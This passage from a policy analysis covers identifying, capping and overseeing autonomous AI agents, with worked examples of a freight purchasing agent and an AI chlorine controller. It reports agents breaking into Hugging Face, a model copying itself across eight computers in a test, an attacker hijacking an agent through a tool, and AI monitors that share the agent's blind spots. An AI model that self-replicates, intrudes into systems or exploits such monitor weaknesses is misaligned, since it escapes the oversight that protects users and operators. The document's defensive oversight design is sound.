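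Checking actions in advance would have an advantage over tracing them later. It works well for a spending limit but less well for the invented certificate. Software could confirm that the sales agent had attached a certificate, but it could tell whether the certificate was genuine only if someone connected the software to the testing laboratory's records.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

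Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule has exceptions, including when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

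The duty protects natural persons, so there is no one to inform when the shop's agent deals only with the factory's agent. If a clerk at the factory answered the shop's messages instead, the duty would probably apply, provided the agent's maker had intended it to deal with people. A cautious maker would have the agent identify itself in every first message, because a person might answer.

Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it. That may cover some messages between agents, but the mark does not identify anyone who could be held responsible. The factory's agent needs information on whose money the shop's agent is spending and how much it may spend. A disclosure rule for dealings between machines would therefore have to cover the principal and the mandate. The EU's duty covers neither, which is sensible because its purpose is to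 stop chatbots from passing as people.

### Registries already in use

Some identity systems for agents are already running, mostly inside companies. Microsoft and Alibaba sell services that give a customer's agents their own identities, and IMDA cites both. ERC-8004, a public registry standard, has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Anyone can create an entry, which belongs to a wallet address and not necessarily to a named person. One person can create thousands of entries, so the number of entries would be a poor measure of the number of real agents.

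The largest identification schemes cover people or companies. More than two and a half million organisations have a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to identify the parties to a trade. In the EU, an investment firm cannot trade for a company that lacks one. Nearly all residents of Singapore use Singpass, the national digital identity. But no national digital identity system yet verifies AI agents, according to Blycha and colleagues. They suggest extending these systems instead of building new ones, which would at least save governments from checking every principal twice.

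The lack of such a system already affects companies. Blycha and colleagues report that some leading banks have started blocking other companies' agents from customers' accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. The drug company MSD by default confines the agents built into its suppliers' software to each supplier's own system. These precautions are reasonable, but if every company took them, the Lisbon shop's agent could not buy from anyone.

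### Privacy and cost

A registry combined with detailed logs could become a record of everything people buy. To avoid this, the November plan leaves names out of the public register. The registrar would know who was responsible for each agent, much as a vehicle authority knows who owns a car, and would disclose it only as the law allowed. The detailed logs would stay with the parties and whoever ran their control layer.

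Leaving out the name only partly protects an agent's owner. If the agent used the same number to buy a pregnancy test from one shop and a cot from another, the two shops could compare records and learn something about the owner. Giving the agent a different number for each seller would make this harder, and the registrar could still link the numbers for a court. People would then have to trust the registrar, so the law should require a good reason for each disclosure and a record of it.

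Small developers could fairly object to the cost. Creating keys is almost free, but companies also have to write mandates, store logs and prove compliance. If this costs €20,000 a year, a company whose agents make a million purchases a year pays two cents per purchase, while one whose agents make a thousand pays €20.

One solution is to increase registration requirements only as the risk grows. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent a number, the middle one records its function and who is responsible for it, and the highest adds a bond and a procedure for disputes. A small developer could also rely on a payment network's credentials. Both approaches take less work than checking every action against the law, and they are probably enough for an agent that buys office stationery.

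### Agents that never register and keys that thieves steal

Criminals will not register their agents, and some agents may have no owner to register them. Blycha and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic let an openly available model try to copy itself across a network of eight computers. The model reached all eight in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into.

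Supporters of registration reply that fewer and fewer companies would deal with an unregistered agent. This is a good answer for an agent that needs many partners, such as one selling chairs across Europe, but a weaker one for an agent that needs a single partner. If 99 of 100 hosting companies turned it away, it could still rent a server from the last. Refusing to trade also does nothing against an agent that takes resources without permission, so it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

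Stolen keys are a problem even when everyone registers, because a signature proves only that someone had the key. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an imaginary company whose purchasing agent has broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments in the agent's name. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

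*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that a thief with the key has full control of a blockchain wallet and that nobody can reverse a completed payment. A bank, by contrast, can at least freeze an account.

Narrow, short-lived permissions limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief who stole the Lisbon agent's key could spend at most €4,500, and only until Friday, provided the bank or wallet checked the running total. The agencies also recommend fresh proof of identity before each sensitive action. Cancelling a key helps only after notice of the cancellation reaches the systems that accept it. In the November plan, software that loses its connection can keep following its last instructions until they expire, so the expiry time determines how long a thief might be able to keep using the key.

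Identity records can also point to the wrong person. If a thief used the factory's key to sell nonexistent chairs, every signature would implicate the factory. Investigators should therefore question the principal first when a signature is valid, but the principal should have a fair chance to show that someone stole the key. Logs that the thief could not alter would help an innocent factory as much as they would help the shop.

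## Oversight designs for two unattended processes

Signed mandates and logs help investigators work out whose agent lost the money, but they do not stop an agent that is still spending. Stopping it takes limits, alarms and a way to switch it off, and the right mix depends heavily on what happens when the process stops. Only one of the two invented processes below can stop at any moment without hurting anybody.

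The first process is a freight company's purchasing agent, which buys traffic forecasts, weather readings and customs data from other companies' agents abroad. It pays $2 each time and makes 700 payments a minute, or about a million a day. The second is an AI controller that sets the chlorine dose at an unstaffed station supplying water to a town of 20,000 people.

### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the damage that a fault does before it ends:

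loss before stopping = actions per minute × loss per action × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

If every payment is bad, the freight company loses 700 × $2 = $1,400 a minute.

| Total time to notice and stop | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $2,800 |
| 1 hour | $84,000 |
| 8 days | About $16.1 million |

Eight days is a plausible figure, because that much time passed between the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own alert on 19 July.

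A partial fault does less damage per minute but may last longer because staff could easily overlook it. If only 1% of payments were bad, the company would lose $14 a minute, or about $161,000 over eight days.

### A cap that works while everyone is asleep

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the fault. The company's payment provider could keep a running total of unconfirmed purchases. Each payment adds $2 to the total, and the provider subtracts it when the company's own database confirms that usable data has arrived. When the total reaches $20,000, the provider refuses further payments.

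The agent reaches the cap in about 14 minutes if every payment is bad, and in about a day if 1% are. The company loses at most $20,000 either way. A speed limit would not hold losses to that amount, because bad payments made at the normal speed would get through for eight days.

The cap does not catch data that arrives in good order but that nobody needs, so the agent also needs a daily budget that a manager has to renew. This budget is $2.1 million, just above normal spending, and is a much weaker protection.

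Both limits have to cover any other agents that the purchasing agent creates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent delegating a task pass on only the permissions the task needs. The agents must also share a single dollar cap, because ten agents with separate $20,000 caps could lose $200,000 in total.

The payment provider should enforce the cap, not the agent, because a limit at the provider works even if the agent has no monitoring during operation and no systematic way to recover from failures. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* that developers typically build agents without either.

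### Six choices for the purchasing agent

Whether an agent is covered should depend on the total it can spend without a person approving each payment, with a threshold of, say, $10,000 a day. A threshold for single payments would miss this agent, because no $2 payment looks important. The best alternative is to cover every agent that uses a card network. That is easier to check, but it would burden agents that buy a shop's stationery and miss those that pay from a cryptocurrency wallet.

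The company should have to report to the authority whenever unconfirmed purchases reach the cap or a payment gets past a limit. Software can detect both events within seconds, and neither depends on anyone being harmed. Requiring reports only for losses above $50,000 would mean fewer reports, but the authority might never hear of the fault, because a working cap would stop the agent long before losses reached that amount.

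The authority in charge should be the payments regulator in the freight company's home country, where the company keeps its staff, records and bank account. The sellers' countries would each see only a small part of the loss. The regulator responsible for the card network is the best alternative. It could freeze payments faster, but it would not know what the company had meant to buy.

The freight company should answer for the agent because it sets the budget and knows which data it needs. A signed mandate and registry entry would link the agent to the company. If a faulty update affected hundreds of customers, the agent's supplier would be the better party to hold responsible, since only the supplier could withdraw the update.

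The company itself bears most of the loss from a bad payment, so the financial backing only has to protect outsiders, including honest sellers whose payments the company reverses along with the bad ones. A $20,000 bond would cover everything still unconfirmed when the agent stopped. Insurance would be better if the agent could do wider harm, such as placing more orders than small sellers can handle, but it would be harder to price.

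The payment provider should stop the agent by automatically refusing its payments. The company's lorries would then run on slightly old forecasts for a while, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The best alternative is a person with a kill function, but if that person took 15 minutes to respond, the agent would spend another $21,000.

Payments already in the queue need attention too, because a five-minute backlog is worth $7,000. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes checking an agent's authority again just before an action takes effect, so that the system can reject the action if its permission has lapsed. So far, the evidence comes from a working version in only one field.

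### Nine real alarms among a thousand

A bad payment can matter even when the amount is small. Ten bad $2 payments total only $20, but one of them might go to a company under sanctions. Suppose 10 of the day's million payments are bad, and monitoring software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It will flag 9 bad payments and about 1,000 good ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is for a bad payment.

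The company could respond to the alerts in several ways. The table is based on two assumptions: a person needs one minute per alert, and a second check would clear 95% of the false alarms but also mistakenly clear 10% of the real ones.

| Response | Bad payments stopped, out of 10 | Good payments held up | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 9 at best | 1,000, until someone clears them | 17 hours |
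| The software blocks every flagged payment | 9 | 1,000 | None |
| A second check runs, and a person reviews what is left | 8 at best | 50, until someone clears them | 1 hour |

Human reviewers may perform far below their best. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused these commands only 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

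Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. Careful staff guarding their employer's money would probably do better than these testers. Still, the decline during a session fits the older finding that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right.

People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the difference may be that plans more often need changing. Even so, the freight company's manager would probably provide better oversight by reviewing a daily buying plan, with its budget and main sellers, than by reviewing a thousand $2 payments.

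A second check reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that adding a slower, more careful check of the actions the first check flagged cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, although the sample had only 52 of them. If 10 in a million actions were dangerous, those rates would mean 4,000 false alarms instead of 85,000, and about one more dangerous action getting through.

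An automatic hold is the best choice for the freight company. Blocking a good $2 purchase does almost no harm, because the agent can buy similar data elsewhere. A hold that nobody reviews should end in refusal, not payment. A second check is more useful when blocking a good action does serious harm. Human review suits actions that are rare and serious, and Anthropic does not recommend its automated check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

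Repeated blocked actions can also trigger oversight. Anthropic's tool stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and prompts a person for instructions, or shuts down if no one is there.

### How many payments to check at random

Monitoring software can miss a whole category of fault, so somebody should also check random payments that it did not flag. If a share *p* of payments is bad, the chance that *n* random picks are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad payment, this must fall to 5%, which gives approximately

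n = 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Share of payments that are bad | Bad payments per day | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 300,000 |

Random checks are therefore good at finding common faults but impractical for finding rare ones. Nobody will check 300,000 payments to find one of ten bad ones. A clean sample of 3,000 is also easy to misread. It is good evidence that fewer than 0.1% of payments are bad, but there could still be nearly 1,000 bad payments a day.

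The formula also fails if the sample is not random. An auditor who took 3,000 payments in a row would cover just over four minutes of the day and could easily miss a fault that lasted from 3 am to 4 am. Sampling at random from the whole day solves this, but even a perfect sample of Monday's payments cannot reveal a fault that occurs only at the end of the month.

Hidden faults are harder to catch. An auditor who recognises only half of the bad payments needs twice as many checks, 6,000 instead of 3,000. If a seller invents plausible weather readings, an auditor who reads only the payment records will never find them. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can make up for a reviewer's ordinary mistakes but not for a lack of understanding. The company could measure how well its auditors recognise bad payments by planting a few and counting how many they find.

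### When two models make the same mistake

The company may want an AI model to judge whether each delivery is genuine, because this is cheap and fast. If that monitor is built on the same model as the purchasing agent, an invented weather reading that fools the agent may well fool the monitor too, because both learned from the same data in the same way.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

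p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the agent and the monitor each accept 10% of false deliveries, the result depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | False deliveries that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% |

The two middle correlations are real averages from a test by Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 openly available models judge true and false statements and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. In one version of the test, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. In another version, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family. Buying the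 monitor from another developer is therefore sensible but not enough, and a more accurate monitor may help more than one from a different developer.

Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. Kohli calculated that nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.39 carry as much information as about two independent ones:

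9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, applied the same formula to 21 judges and got 2.6.

Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies, but the trend gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

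AI monitors are still useful. Versions of Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, 17% of the 52 cases from real use, and 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to expose the check's weaknesses. These rates differ enough that the freight company should not assume any of them would hold for payments. It should measure its own monitor and back it up with a safeguard that is not a language model and has separate information. The running total of unconfirmed purchases partly does this, if the database confirms deliveries against other data rather than just accepting the seller's claim.

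### Six choices for the chlorine station

The dosing station adds chlorine to river water that another plant has already filtered. It sends 5,000 litres a minute to a tank that holds eight hours' supply for the town. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and far too much can make people ill.

| Decision | Choice | Reason | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage trigger | Any automatic dosing of a public water supply | The people at risk are at the tap, whether or not anyone works at the station | The amount of chlorine stored, which protects neighbours from a leak but not customers from a wrong dose |
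| Event triggers | Chlorine outside set limits, or two gauges that disagree | They can appear before anyone is ill | Reports of illness, which work even if the gauges fail but may come days later |
| Authority in charge | The town's drinking-water regulator | It can test the water and order a public warning | A national cybersecurity agency, if one software fault affects many towns |
| Answerable party | The water utility, with a named operator | It can send someone to the station | The controller's supplier, for faults that only it can repair |
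| Financial backing | Insurance | The cost could range from a day's bottled water to thousands of sick people | A fund shared by many utilities, if insurers exclude AI |
| Means of stopping | Take control away from the AI and keep the water flowing | A town without water is in danger too | Stop the station for as long as the tank can supply the town |

The delay formula works for litres as well as dollars. If dosing stopped completely, an alarm came after five minutes and an operator then needed an hour to drive to the station, 325,000 litres of untreated water would enter the tank. If backup equipment took over within two minutes, at most 10,000 litres would enter.

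The station should therefore act in stages. Oregon Drinking Water Services, the state regulator, recommends a similar arrangement in *SCADA Alarms for Treatment Plants* (2021). Its worksheet has one setting at which the system phones an operator and another at which it shuts down. Operators also record whether they have tested the alarm and the automatic dialler. In the United States, the chlorine in treated water from rivers and lakes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours as the water enters the pipes, according to eCFR. The invented station could phone the operator when chlorine falls to 0.5 milligrams per litre, switch to backup equipment at 0.35 and stop sending water to the tank at 0.2. It would need similar upper limits to prevent an overdose.

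These limits depend on the gauges, so the station should have two that work in different ways. A dangerous reading from either should be enough to act on, which was not the case with the probes at Taum Sauk. The eCFR also requires operators to check continuous chlorine gauges against a hand-taken sample at least every five days, unless the state has approved another procedure. These samples give the utility separate information that software at the station cannot supply.

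The utility should report every real switch to backup equipment to the regulator as a near miss, even if the water stayed safe. It should also record false alarms, because they led to the weakening of the probes at Taum Sauk. Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* requires operators of plants that treat river or lake water to give the state a list of the alarms from their six-month trial before they can run the plant unattended. A regulator can see from this list whether staff are likely to start ignoring the alarms or switching them off.

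### When stopping is dangerous

The freight company loses only some fresh data if the purchasing agent is switched off. Switching off the water is more dangerous because it could leave the fire brigade with dry hydrants, and low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their plan for registering agents, citing the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that ending an agent's work may be costly or impractical where a lot depends on it.

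American water law requires a system that uses unfiltered river or lake water to either stop delivery automatically when chlorine falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre or have backup equipment, with its own power supply and an alarm, that keeps the chlorine flowing. If the state decides that an automatic stop would create an unreasonable health risk or interfere with firefighting, the system must have the backup equipment.

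Stored water makes it safe to stop the station. Wisconsin allows remote or automated operation only if the water system has enough storage for people to respond to a problem and solve it. If the tank holds eight hours of water, an operator who arrives within an hour has at least seven hours left for repairs. But if firefighters drew another 5,000 litres a minute, the full tank would last only four hours. The control system should therefore check the tank level as well as the chlorine reading before it stops the station.

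Restarting is also risky, because the fault that caused the shutdown may still be there. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* allows equipment to shut down water treatment automatically but requires a person to restart it. However, certain plants that treat only groundwater in closed equipment may restart automatically.

For most faults, the station can avoid a full stop by switching from the AI to a simpler backup controller. This controller could add a fixed amount of chlorine per litre, using a separate pump and its own power supply. It would waste some chlorine and respond poorly to changes in the river, but any operator could understand it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), advises operators to set thresholds at which a system returns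 to non-AI control.

### Permission that runs out

An alarm protects nobody if it is broken or if no one answers it. A dead man's switch avoids this weakness because the process loses its permission to run unless something keeps renewing it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites a proposal to build this idea into agents' credentials, making them "heartbeat-bound", a term taken from the regular signal that a computer sends to show it is working.

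The purchasing agent's permission could last ten minutes at a time. If renewals stopped, the agent could spend at most another $14,000. The condition for renewal matters most. A signal that shows only that the agent is running would be useless, because Knight Capital's faulty server was also running. A separate program should renew the permission only if deliveries match payments, the log is arriving and spending is within the budget. The manager's daily approval then covers what software cannot judge, such as whether the company still needs the data.

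At the chlorine station, the AI's permission to change the dose could last 15 minutes. A separate program would renew it only while the two gauges agreed and their readings were plausible. If the permission ran out, the backup controller would take over and the water would keep flowing. Wisconsin requires daily operator visits to unattended plants that treat water for acute contaminants, so the AI could also lose its permission if nobody had signed in at the station for 36 hours.

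Federal water rules already contain a permission of this kind. If a continuous chlorine gauge fails, staff may instead take samples by hand every four hours for up to five working days, according to the eCFR. At an unstaffed station, the need to take six samples a day is a strong reason to repair the gauge quickly.

A dead man's switch can also cause trouble when the process it controls is working properly. If a utility ran 50 stations and renewed their permissions over one network, a network failure would make all 50 fall back to their simple controllers within 15 minutes. The water would probably stay safe for a while, but three on-call operators could not visit every station that night. Each station should therefore make its short-term checks on site and use the network only to tell people what happened.
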